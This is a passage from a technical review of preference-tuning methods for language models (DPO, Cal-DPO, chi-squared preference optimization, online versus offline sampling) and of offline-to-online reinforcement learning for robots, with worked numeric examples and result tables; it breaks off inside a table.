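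Probabilities have to add up to 1, so any probability that both answers lose goes to answers outside the pair, and the comparison contains no information about those. DPO can therefore shift probability towards unfamiliar answers, which is the opposite of CQL's pessimistic approach of lowering the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. A robot's low estimate for a good action may do no harm until online training begins, but a language model with a low implicit reward for a good answer already writes that answer less often.

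A closer parallel to this problem exists in control. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a preference-learning method for control in which a separate network produces the implicit reward. Its outputs don't have to add up to 1, so the method needs an explicit penalty to set the overall level of the rewards. Removing the penalty lowered the method's score on the simulated Hopper robot.

### Why preferred answers become less likely

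The implicit reward of preferred answers often falls in practice. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tracked implicit rewards while training a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward gap between preferred and rejected answers kept growing, but the reward of the preferred answers fell below zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on test data, so it isn't limited to the pairs used in training.

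The probability of the preferred answer falls even though the gradient of the loss pushes it up and pushes the probability of the rejected answer down. There are two main explanations for this.

#### Similar answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reduced the problem to a single prompt and one-token answers. They trained three models with DPO on pairs such as "Yes" over "No", and the probability of the preferred token fell in every run. With Llama 3 8B and "Yes" over "No", it fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

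In their explanation, a model chooses a token by representing the text so far as a list of numbers, the *hidden embedding*, and comparing it with a fixed-length list for each token. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction that separates the two tokens. Since both are refusals, that direction may have little to do with refusing.

In a simplified model with one number per token, "Never" might be −3, "No" −2 and "Yes" +2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden embedding upwards. One unit of movement has this effect:

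| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −3 | 8% | 1% |
| No | −2 | 90% | 45% |
| Yes | +2 | 2% | 54% |

"No" is now about 30 times as likely as "Never", up from 11 times, so the loss has improved, but the most likely answer is "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden embeddings of both answers. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, and the sets with more similar pairs always produced a larger fall in the probability of the preferred answers. In the sets with the least similar pairs, the preferred answers became more likely. The edit distance between the answers, which is the number of token changes needed to turn one into the other, did not predict the fall.

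This can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar drop on held-out prompts. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an imitation loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

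Whether a fall in the preferred answer's probability is harmful, though, depends on what the model writes instead. If the probability moves to a paraphrase, the model's behaviour hardly changes.

#### Unlikely rejected answers

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) attributes the fall to a *squeezing effect*, which occurs when training pushes down a token that was already unlikely. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and one large training step pushes down the last. The gradient raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. If the step acts directly on the scores, the new probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The top token gains about ten percentage points, less than one of them from the token that was pushed down and the rest from the two that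 training didn't target.

The upward push on the preferred token cancels this side effect when the preferred and rejected tokens compete at the same position. Once two long answers diverge, the pushes on the two answers act on different text and no longer cancel exactly.

Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the probability of nearly every kind of answer they tracked fell, including paraphrases of the preferred answer. To find where the probability went, they recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer. The total log probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. These tokens may not form a good answer, and a model that assigns them too much probability may start producing repetitive text.

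To fix this, they propose imitating both the preferred and the rejected answers during SFT, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. Before DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred the resulting model to an ordinary one only 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred it 69% of the time and Claude 60%. This is another case where the worse SFT checkpoint became the better model after the next stage.

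*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to directions of high curvature in the loss, and reduces it with a training method that avoids high-curvature regions.

The two explanations lead to different advice. Squeezing should be weaker when the model itself wrote the rejected answers, because those answers tend to be more probable under the model. But the model also wrote the refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, and its refusal rate still collapsed. So even with the model's own answers, practitioners still need to check whether the answers in each pair really differ.

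#### Falls that are corrections

Some of the fall may be legitimate. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a training step on the average loss raises an answer's probability only if the answer wins more often than the model's implicit rewards predict. If an answer wins 70% of its comparisons and the implicit rewards predict 80%, DPO lowers its probability.

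Removing the push against rejected answers would also have a drawback. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this push may be part of why DPO generalises better than SFT. Olmo 3's results are consistent with this, since imitating only the better answers made the model worse.

### Cal-DPO

Xiao and colleagues' method fixes the level of the implicit rewards by giving each answer a target. The loss is

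$$-\log\sigma(\ell^+-\ell^-)+\Big(\ell^+-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\ell^-+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the log ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. With β = 0.1, the targets are +5 and −5. Log ratios of +1 and −1 now add 32 to the loss, while −9 and −11 add 232, so the loss no longer treats them alike.

Xiao and colleagues call an implicit reward calibrated if it equals the true reward. Preference pairs don't contain true rewards, so the method assigns +½ to every preferred answer and −½ to every rejected one, however much the two differ. The targets also can't hold for whole classes of answers. A log ratio of +5 means an answer has become 148 times as likely, but if the reference model already writes answers of the preferred kind half the time, their total probability can at most double.

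The main test used a 7-billion-parameter model and a standard collection of preference pairs, UltraFeedback. The table compares it with DPO and with CPO, which adds imitation of the preferred answers:

| Method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 28.1 | 3.2 | 27.6 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 10.5 | 26.7 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 13.3 | 27.0 |
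| Cal-DPO | 34.9 | 21.7 | 28.4 |

DPO lost 6 points on school mathematics, while Cal-DPO gained 7. CPO closed most of that gap with a simpler method. Cal-DPO and CPO were nearly level on summarization, where GPT-4 chose Cal-DPO's summaries over the dataset's preferred ones 59.4% of the time and CPO's 58.9%. Only the gain in following instructions clearly depended on Cal-DPO's targets.

Later work has looked for other ways to stop the fall. According to *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), RC-DPO leaves the value of the DPO loss unchanged but multiplies the preferred answer's gradient by a factor and divides the rejected answer's gradient by the same factor. This changes the balance between the two gradients without having to choose a target reward.

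Cal-DPO and Cal-QL differ in almost every respect:

| | Cal-QL | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| What it adjusts | A critic's estimate of the learned policy's value | The policy's own probabilities for stored answers |
| Target | At or above the reference policy's return | Equal to a fixed number |
| Source of the target | Recorded returns | A convention, +½ or −½ |
| Problem it addresses | Poor actions overtaking good ones online | Preferred answers becoming less likely offline |
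| Tested in an online stage | Yes | No |

Cal-DPO therefore provides no evidence for or against using Cal-QL's floor in a language model.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

Setting the rewards of stored answers doesn't determine what happens to answers outside the data. There are several ways to make preference tuning more conservative about those answers.

The most common form of pessimism is the KL penalty, which DPO includes through β. The penalty still allows large departures from the reference model. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the penalty can make an answer up to about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as the reference model does. A rare answer whose reward is overestimated can therefore dominate the policy's outputs.

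RLHF can also use an ensemble of reward models. A developer trains several models on different samples of the comparisons and uses the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three models give a familiar answer 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and an unusual one 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5. The unusual answer has the higher average, but using the lowest score favors the familiar one, 0.7 to 0.2. An ensemble doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake, which is a real risk if they learned from similar data.

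#### Chi-squared preference optimization

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) replaces DPO's log u with u + log u, where u is the ratio π/π_ref. This change, together with a limit on extreme values, gives chi-squared preference optimization (χPO). The extra u corresponds to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL when a policy makes rare answers common. With the same rewards and β as before, an answer's probability can increase at most roughly elevenfold.

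One of their examples shows the difference. A model can give answers A, B, C or D, and the dataset happens to contain only A and D. Two reward functions fit the data equally well, one that rates B highly and one that rates C highly. Training picks the wrong one. With β = 0.1 and these starting probabilities, the formulas give:

| Answer | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
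|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO makes both A and D less likely, even though A won its comparisons, because it relies heavily on a wrong estimate that C is the best answer. This is a third way that preferred answers can lose probability, and more data would fix it. χPO has the same wrong estimate but relies on it less. The drawback is that if C really had been the best answer, χPO would have produced it far less often than DPO.

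The guarantee compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π\*. With high probability, and leaving out constants,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C^{\pi^*}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

J is the average true reward, n the number of pairs, R the largest possible reward, V a limit on differences between implicit rewards, |Π| the number of policies the model can represent, and δ the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. A policy that always answers A has C = 2, because the reference model writes A half the time. A policy that always answers B has C = 20, so guaranteeing results equally close to that policy takes ten times as many pairs.

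χPO should do about as well as any policy that the data covers well. DPO's bound depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, so it guarantees practically nothing for a language model. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding an imitation loss to DPO doesn't generally give it χPO's guarantee, although that loss did preserve refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that real data often violates. Human preferences must follow the logistic model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer this kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences. The reference model must have written both answers in each pair, but two other models wrote the answers in Olmo 3's pairs. Getting the full bound also requires setting β according to the coverage, which a developer doesn't know.

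In small experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, with GPT-4o as judge. At β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, a usual setting for DPO, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons against a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, which is no real difference. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With β ten times smaller and one pass, the figures were 50.6% and 14.7%. χPO mainly protected against badly chosen settings.

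Two papers extend the theory. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for another pessimistic variant of DPO, but only for finite sets of prompts and answers. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) proves one for a method that also uses ratings, combined with a chi-squared penalty.

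### Whether a repaired scale helps the online stage

In robotics, Cal-QL's correction was useful because it improved online fine-tuning. No published experiment seems to have tested whether correcting the scale of DPO's implicit rewards improves later reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues leave online training to future work.

The nearest evidence comes from Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model from both the SFT and the DPO checkpoint. Starting from DPO gave better overall results, though the SFT model did nearly as well on the AIME problems. They chose the training prompts separately for each checkpoint, so the runs differed in more than their starting point. The result favours including DPO, but it doesn't measure the fall in probabilities or any benefit of preventing it. *Thomson* (2026) also uses DPO to prepare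 a model for reinforcement learning, and chooses its mixture of preference data so that no skill lags far behind. However, it scores the mixtures before reinforcement learning. Such scores can be a poor guide to the results afterwards, as Misra and colleagues found in their experiments.

Scale itself may not matter. GRPO scores fresh answers with a separate reward, so it never uses DPO's implicit rewards as value estimates. Even if a developer used them as the reward, GRPO's usual normalization within each group would remove any offset or scale factor shared by all answers to a prompt. If the online stage has a KL penalty measured from the DPO model, every log ratio starts again at zero.

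The success of online training after DPO could depend on which answers the model still writes. If DPO moves probability to a bad answer that the model now writes often, online training can penalize it. But if a good kind of answer becomes 8,000 times rarer, falling from 10% of answers to 0.00125%, the share of eight-answer groups that contain at least one example falls from 57% to about 0.01%, and GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce. The log ratio for one stored answer can't distinguish these cases, because the lost probability may have moved to paraphrases of that answer.

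A direct experiment would start from one SFT checkpoint and one set of preference pairs. It would train three versions with DPO, Cal-DPO and χPO, and include a fourth without preference tuning. For the three tuned versions, it would use checkpoints that separate held-out pairs equally well, so that they differ mainly in the level of their implicit rewards. All four versions would then go through the same GRPO run, with the same prompts and several random seeds. Repeating the experiment with pairs of very similar answers and with pairs of clearly different answers would vary how far the probability of the preferred answers falls.

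Before GRPO, the researchers would record pass@64, the share of prompt groups with mixed rewards, and the log ratios of preferred answers. Afterwards they would compare the depth of any initial drop, the recovery time and the final held-out scores, including refusals. If the repaired versions had higher final scores only where they also had a higher pass@64, the benefit would come from keeping good answers likely enough to be sampled. Higher final scores at equal pass@64 would be better evidence that the reward scale itself matters.

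## How much fresh sampling preference tuning needs

The DPO loss compares only two stored answers at a time. As training changes the model, it begins to write answers that resemble neither, and a fixed dataset can't show whether those answers are good. A developer can instead have the model write new answers during training and build new pairs from them. Doing this after every update is slow, so the developer has to choose how often to do it.

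### Offline, semi-online and online tuning

Preference tuning methods differ in how often they refresh the copy of the model that generates the answers. Let s be the number of training updates between refreshes. In *online* tuning, s is 1, so every pair of answers comes from the current model. In *offline* tuning, s is infinite, and all pairs come from a fixed source. *Semi-online* tuning covers everything in between, including iterative DPO, which usually goes through a whole dataset before each refresh.

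*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) varied s while keeping most other things the same. All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The math runs used about 260,000 problems and checked each final answer automatically. Each DPO pair had one correct and one wrong answer, and prompts with no such pair were skipped for that step, much as GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward. The runs on open-ended tasks used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. A reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair.

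The offline pairs came from the starting model, so the comparison measures the harm from stale answers separately from any effect of using answers from a different source. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks use another language model to judge the answers.

| Method | s | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
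| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every one. The differences among the refreshed methods are about the size of the reported errors, so their order means little. On AlpacaEval, all the refreshed methods scored far above offline DPO. The results on Arena-Hard are less clear, since the run with s = 10 scored only 5 points above offline DPO and 7 below online DPO.

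An interval of 100 updates also covers a different share of the prompts in each task. The mathematics run used 64 prompts per update, so it went through 6,400 prompts between refreshes, a small part of the collection. The open-ended run used 32 prompts per update, so 100 updates would have covered its 1,000 prompts about three times.

The mathematics comparison is flawed because the semi-online and online DPO runs also updated the reference model, while the offline run kept it fixed. Part of the gap could come from those models being freer to move away from the starting model. In online DPO, keeping the reference model fixed risked a collapse in answer length. But the open-ended runs all kept it fixed, and offline DPO was still clearly worse.

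Fresh sampling also seems to have avoided a common problem in offline DPO, where preferred answers become less likely. Adding an imitation loss on those answers didn't help in mathematics, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the answers not having become much less likely.

Online DPO on conversations alone didn't protect skills outside that task, and the Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on conversations and maths together gave 57.3, with a slightly higher AlpacaEval score than training on conversations alone. Answers to the open-ended prompts also grew longer during training because the reward model scored longer answers higher, so the team corrected for length when choosing checkpoints.

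### Why stale answers teach less

It isn't obvious that fresh answers should help in RLHF, because the reward model learns from the same stored comparisons that DPO uses. New answers therefore add no information about what people prefer, whereas a robot that acts online usually gets a real reward for each attempt.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) looked for the cause of that gap using T5 language models, mostly with 770 million parameters, and four preference datasets. In place of human judges, a preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled the stored pairs and judged the final models. Offline runs trained directly on its labels, while online runs used them to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled fresh answers. Both used IPO, a relative of DPO that trains the difference in log ratios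 toward a fixed target.

At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online models generally won more comparisons, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. This was despite more tuning of the offline settings. The team then tested five explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online runs see more varied answers | Save all pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on one dataset |
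| The stored answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online model | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| Offline models are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare accuracy on pairs with win rate | Almost no relation between them |
| The contrast between two answers causes the trouble | Imitate only the preferred answers | Gap remained on two of three datasets |
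| The models are too small | Use 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, so shuffling removes only the match between each pair and what the model was writing at that point in training. A little shuffling did no harm, which fits the later success of semi-online DPO. In the offline datasets that worked best, at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model or something close to it.

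Tang and colleagues took this design from Ostrovski and colleagues' 2021 work on the "tandem effect" in ordinary reinforcement learning. That work compared an agent that gathers data with one that learns passively from the same data, and the passive agent did worse there too. IPO has no critic, so bootstrapping can't be the only reason that learning from fixed data does worse.

#### When fresh answers matter most

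Fresh data helps more when training has to move the model further from its initial behaviour. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) showed this with artificial rewards for answer length. Fresher data led to faster learning and better results when the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, but freshness hardly mattered when the reward favoured answers of average length. In a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, fresher data again led to a higher reward.

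They also studied what they call a negative gradient, the push that makes bad answers less likely. DPO has this push even offline, and it did better than imitating the preferred answers whenever the starting model rarely produced good ones. Combining this push with fresh sampling worked better still. On the tasks that rewarded short answers, online DPO learned faster than both offline DPO and PPO.

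A likely reason is that fresh sampling trains the model against mistakes it still makes. Once a bad answer has become rare, the model stops producing it, so training stops pushing its probability down. With stored data, training keeps penalizing the same bad answer on every pass, however unlikely it has become, which risks the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described.

The experiments don't establish a safe interval between refreshes. In the shortest-answer task, PPO learned more slowly with three or four updates per batch of answers than with one or two. Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs in mathematics tolerated a hundred updates between refreshes, but they used different losses, tasks and models.

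### What the data must cover

A small example shows what a fixed dataset leaves open. Suppose it contains two answers to a prompt, A and B, and people prefer A three times out of four. The reference model writes each of them 49.5% of the time. The other 1% goes to answer C, which isn't in the data. With β = 0.5, the DPO loss is lowest when A is nine times as likely as B. Both of these models achieve that:

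| | A | B | C | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 |
| Model 1 | 89.1% | 9.9% | 1% | 0.36 |
| Model 2 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 3.86 |

More comparisons between A and B could never distinguish Model 1 from Model 2. Model 2 writes C nine times out of ten, so a few fresh answers from each model would reveal the difference, and a reward model could then score C. Even without a score, a KL penalty measured on fresh answers would show that Model 2 had moved more than ten times as far from the reference model as Model 1 had.

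Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this difference into a theorem. They measure coverage by the largest factor by which a policy π can raise the probability of any answer:

$$\max_{x,\,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C.$$

*Global coverage* means that this holds for every possible policy, while *local coverage* means that it holds for every policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. DPO needs global coverage. Without it, a model can fit the stored answers almost perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly on reward minus KL penalty. Local coverage is enough for RLHF, because RLHF measures the KL penalty on fresh answers and uses a reward model whose scores are bounded. Together, these keep the trained policy close enough to the reference model for local coverage to apply.

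In both cases, the upper bound on the gap to the best policy is proportional to C times the square root of the average squared error in the reward. A language model gives every text some probability, so global coverage formally holds, but an answer with a probability of one in a billion can raise C to as much as a billion. Local coverage is never worse than global coverage, but it can still be poor because a KL penalty does little to stop the policy from making rare answers much more likely.

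Robot recordings leave the same kind of hole, which only a trial or a trustworthy model of the physics can fill.

#### Fresh answers without labels

Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, needs no labels for its fresh answers. It minimises

$$\text{DPO loss on stored pairs}\;+\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\text{ on fresh answers},$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the first term treats Models 1 and 2 alike and the second favours Model 1.

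On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, with GPT-4 as judge. Its KL divergence was also lower, at 49 against DPO's 69. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO scored 30.7 on AlpacaEval and DPO scored 28.4. PPO still did better than HyPO on summarisation, which is unsurprising because the unlabelled answers HyPO uses can stop the model from drifting but can't teach it which new answers are better.

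#### Coverage that improves during training

When fresh answers are also labelled, each round can improve the next. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large enough first batch moves the model closer to the best policy, so the second batch contains more of the answers that policy would give, and so on. In the paper's simplified setting, reducing the error to ε takes roughly C/ε² comparisons when all the answers come from the starting model, but only about C ln(1/ε) when each round uses the updated one, where C is a related measure of coverage. For an error of 0.1, that is 100C against 2.3C, leaving out constants.

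The result assumes that the labels always follow the true preferences, including for answers unlike any seen before. A learned judge can't promise that.

### When stored answers do as well or better

In experiments where offline tuning beats online tuning, the judge is often unreliable. *CroCo* (2026) compares offline and online DPO for Danish, using an existing reward model to score the answers. Offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of it. The paper's explanation is that online training kept finding features the reward model overrates, whereas offline training used that model only once, to label a fixed set of answers. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also reports that offline tuning won when a 0.5-billion-parameter model labelled the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model. As the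 larger model changed, its answers became less like those the smaller one had learned to judge.

Tang and colleagues saw early signs of this. Their preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, and performance eventually fell in both online and offline runs.

Stored answers can also be better because a different model wrote them. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's own answers with pairs from UltraFeedback, which other models had written, both labeled by the same preference model. Llama 3 8B Instruct gained more from its own answers, rising from 24.6 to 34.0 on AlpacaEval, against 27.7 with the stored pairs. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model fresh from SFT gained more from the stored pairs, rising from 8.1 to 20.8, against 13.7 with its own answers. After that first round on stored pairs,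 a second round on its own answers raised its score to 33.3, while a second round on stored pairs raised it to 23.8. Phi-2 hardly improved with either.

Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs variety and later needs high-quality answers close to its own. This agrees with the evidence on starting points for GRPO, where online training has nothing to reinforce if the model never writes a good answer. It also doesn't conflict with the results of Lanchantin and colleagues, whose offline pairs contained only the starting model's own answers and so couldn't introduce anything new.

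A third possibility is that the advantage of online methods comes partly from their labels. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributes much of iterative DPO's lead to its separate preference model. The proposed offline method learns from that model's estimated probabilities instead of win-or-lose labels, and it performed about as well as iterative DPO with roughly 42% less training time. This is hard to reconcile fully with Tang and colleagues' results, since their offline runs had labels from the best judge available and still lost. But those labels were win-or-lose choices, so the runs didn't test the benefit of probabilities.

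#### Learning to code from old submissions

Stored data can bring large gains when it already resembles what the model writes. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained six code models with up to 7 billion parameters on 8,321 human submissions to 609 programming problems. Rewards came from recorded test results, so this was offline reinforcement learning, not preference tuning. Before training, the models already gave most tokens in the submissions the highest probability, or close to it. On a benchmark of simple Python problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 64% to 79%, and the 0.5-billion-parameter one from 0% to 48%. Each model trained for less than seven hours on a single GPU. In *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Anand, Wu and colleagues likewise found offline training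 especially useful for small models and hard problems.

By the tenth pass over the data, five of the six models had fallen to 11% or lower, and the larger Qwen model scored 0%. That model's score collapsed as the tokens of the wrong submissions fell further and further below its preferred ones, as would be expected from training repeatedly against the same stored mistakes. Swapping in other submissions to the same problems raised the smallest model's score a little more, from 42% to 46%.

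The peak scores also overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers picked the best pass and learning rate on the same benchmark they report. They ran no matching online training for comparison. In their examples, the smallest model at first repeated the question and then produced nonsense, so part of its improvement was learning to answer with code.

Between the extremes, a developer can sample once from the starting model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating a batch of the model's own answers before training and mixing them with older pairs. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent with DPO on about 21,000 pairs from its own SFT model, because training such an agent online is expensive. Tang and colleagues' finding about answers close to the SFT model supports sampling once, at least for a short run in which the model doesn't change much.

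### What a fresh answer costs

A robot gathers fresh data by moving its hardware in real time, so gathering it faster takes more machines. A language model needs only computation to write a complete answer, and many copies can write at once. Lanchantin and colleagues used 8 GPUs to generate answers and 32 to train on them in their single-task runs. Semi-online training makes generation easier still, because the model's copies can write the answers for a whole interval in parallel while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that semi-online training would suit agents, whose long attempts would otherwise delay every update.

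A newly sampled answer still has to be judged. In mathematics or programming, an automatic check can do this at little cost. For helpfulness or tone, the standard is what people prefer, and asking them involves some of the expense and delay of robot trials. The open-ended runs made 1,500 updates with 32 prompts each, or up to 48,000 pairs. At one minute per pair, a person would need up to 800 hours to judge them.

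A longer refresh interval shortens the wait for labels but doesn't reduce this work. If each batch of labels took a day to come back, 1,500 updates would take more than four years with s = 1 and 150 days with s = 10.

Most developers avoid the delay by using a reward model to judge answers. Tajwar and colleagues point out that this makes "online" preference tuning a form of offline reinforcement learning with a learned model, like a robot practising in a simulator built from its own recordings. The answers are new, but the reward model still scores them based on the older human comparisons it was trained on. A developer with a limited budget for human labels can spend it on recent answers, first to measure how often the reward model's judgments still match people's and then, if agreement has fallen, to retrain it before sampling more.

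## Holding the model near its starting point, and when to let go

Changing the data or the critic protects a policy only indirectly. A developer can also constrain the policy directly by penalizing it for behaving differently from the checkpoint it started the online stage from. RLHF has long done this with its KL penalty. In robotics, two papers from late 2026 test related ways to prevent the early drop in performance.

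### The KL penalty

Let π₀ be a frozen copy of the starting policy. In each state s, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the value estimates stay fixed, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}.$$

This is the formula behind DPO, with Q in place of the reward.

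Suppose the starting policy chooses grip A 90% of the time and grip B 10% of the time. The critic estimates A's value at 0.5, which is right, and B's at 0.8, which may be wrong.

| β | Probability of B | Average return if B is worth 0.8 | Average return if B is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
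| 0.03 | over 99.9% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With β = 1, a badly wrong estimate loses only 0.01 per attempt, but a correct one gains only 0.01. A strong penalty therefore makes the most sense early in the online stage, before the critic has learned from the robot's own attempts.

For language models, developers usually apply the penalty token by token. Bista explains that the penalty on each token is about β(log π − log π₀), while the reward model's score comes at the end of the answer. If a token's probability has risen from 10% to 40%, its penalty is 1.39β.

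### Remedies that did not stop the collapse

*ANCHOR* pretrained simulated robots with CQL and then fine-tuned them without the old recordings, the setting WSRL was developed for. Performance often collapsed early, so the paper tried several remedies on four tasks.

Neither a longer warm-up nor more critic updates per step reliably prevented the collapse. Adjusting the strength of Cal-QL's penalty helped in two large ant mazes, but not consistently elsewhere. Changing the batch size, learning rates, network size, layer normalisation or length of offline training did not consistently help.

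In one experiment, the team constrained the critic directly. They converted the offline and current critics' values into probabilities over actions and penalised the KL divergence between the two. A stronger penalty slowed the critic's change, but success rates still collapsed.

The team also looked for a warning sign of collapse. If wrong estimates were leading the policy away from good behaviour, the current critic should often rate the new policy's action higher in states where the critic from the end of training rates the offline policy's action higher. In some runs these disagreements became more frequent without a collapse, and in others a collapse occurred without any clear increase. The size of the critic's updates predicted collapses no better. These diagnostics used only three random seeds, and the end-of-training critic used as the standard was itself a learned estimate.

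In another control, keeping the old data improved the final result but did not prevent the early collapse. With the old data kept but CQL's penalty removed, the success rate fell by 50 points on average, about the same as with neither (51 points). Keeping both reduced the fall to 40 points, but final success was 75%, compared with 85% with the old data alone.

### A penalty that fades to zero

ANCHOR adds a KL penalty to the policy's objective and reduces its strength in a straight line:

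$$\beta_t=\beta_0\,\max\!\left(1-\frac{t}{T},\,0\right).$$

With β₀ = 1 and T = 80,000, β is 0.5 after 40,000 steps and zero from step 80,000 onwards. The team set T between 40,000 and 160,000 in runs of 400,000 online steps. The critic learns only from new data. The team kept a reduced CQL penalty for the two kitchen tasks and removed it for the other four.

The table compares ANCHOR with WSRL. The drop is the starting success rate minus the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps, in percentage points. Wang and colleagues instead measure the drop relative to the starting score.

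| Task | ANCHOR: start → final | ANCHOR: drop | WSRL: start → final | WSRL: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, random goals | 33% → 97% | 10 | 24% → 68% | 7 |
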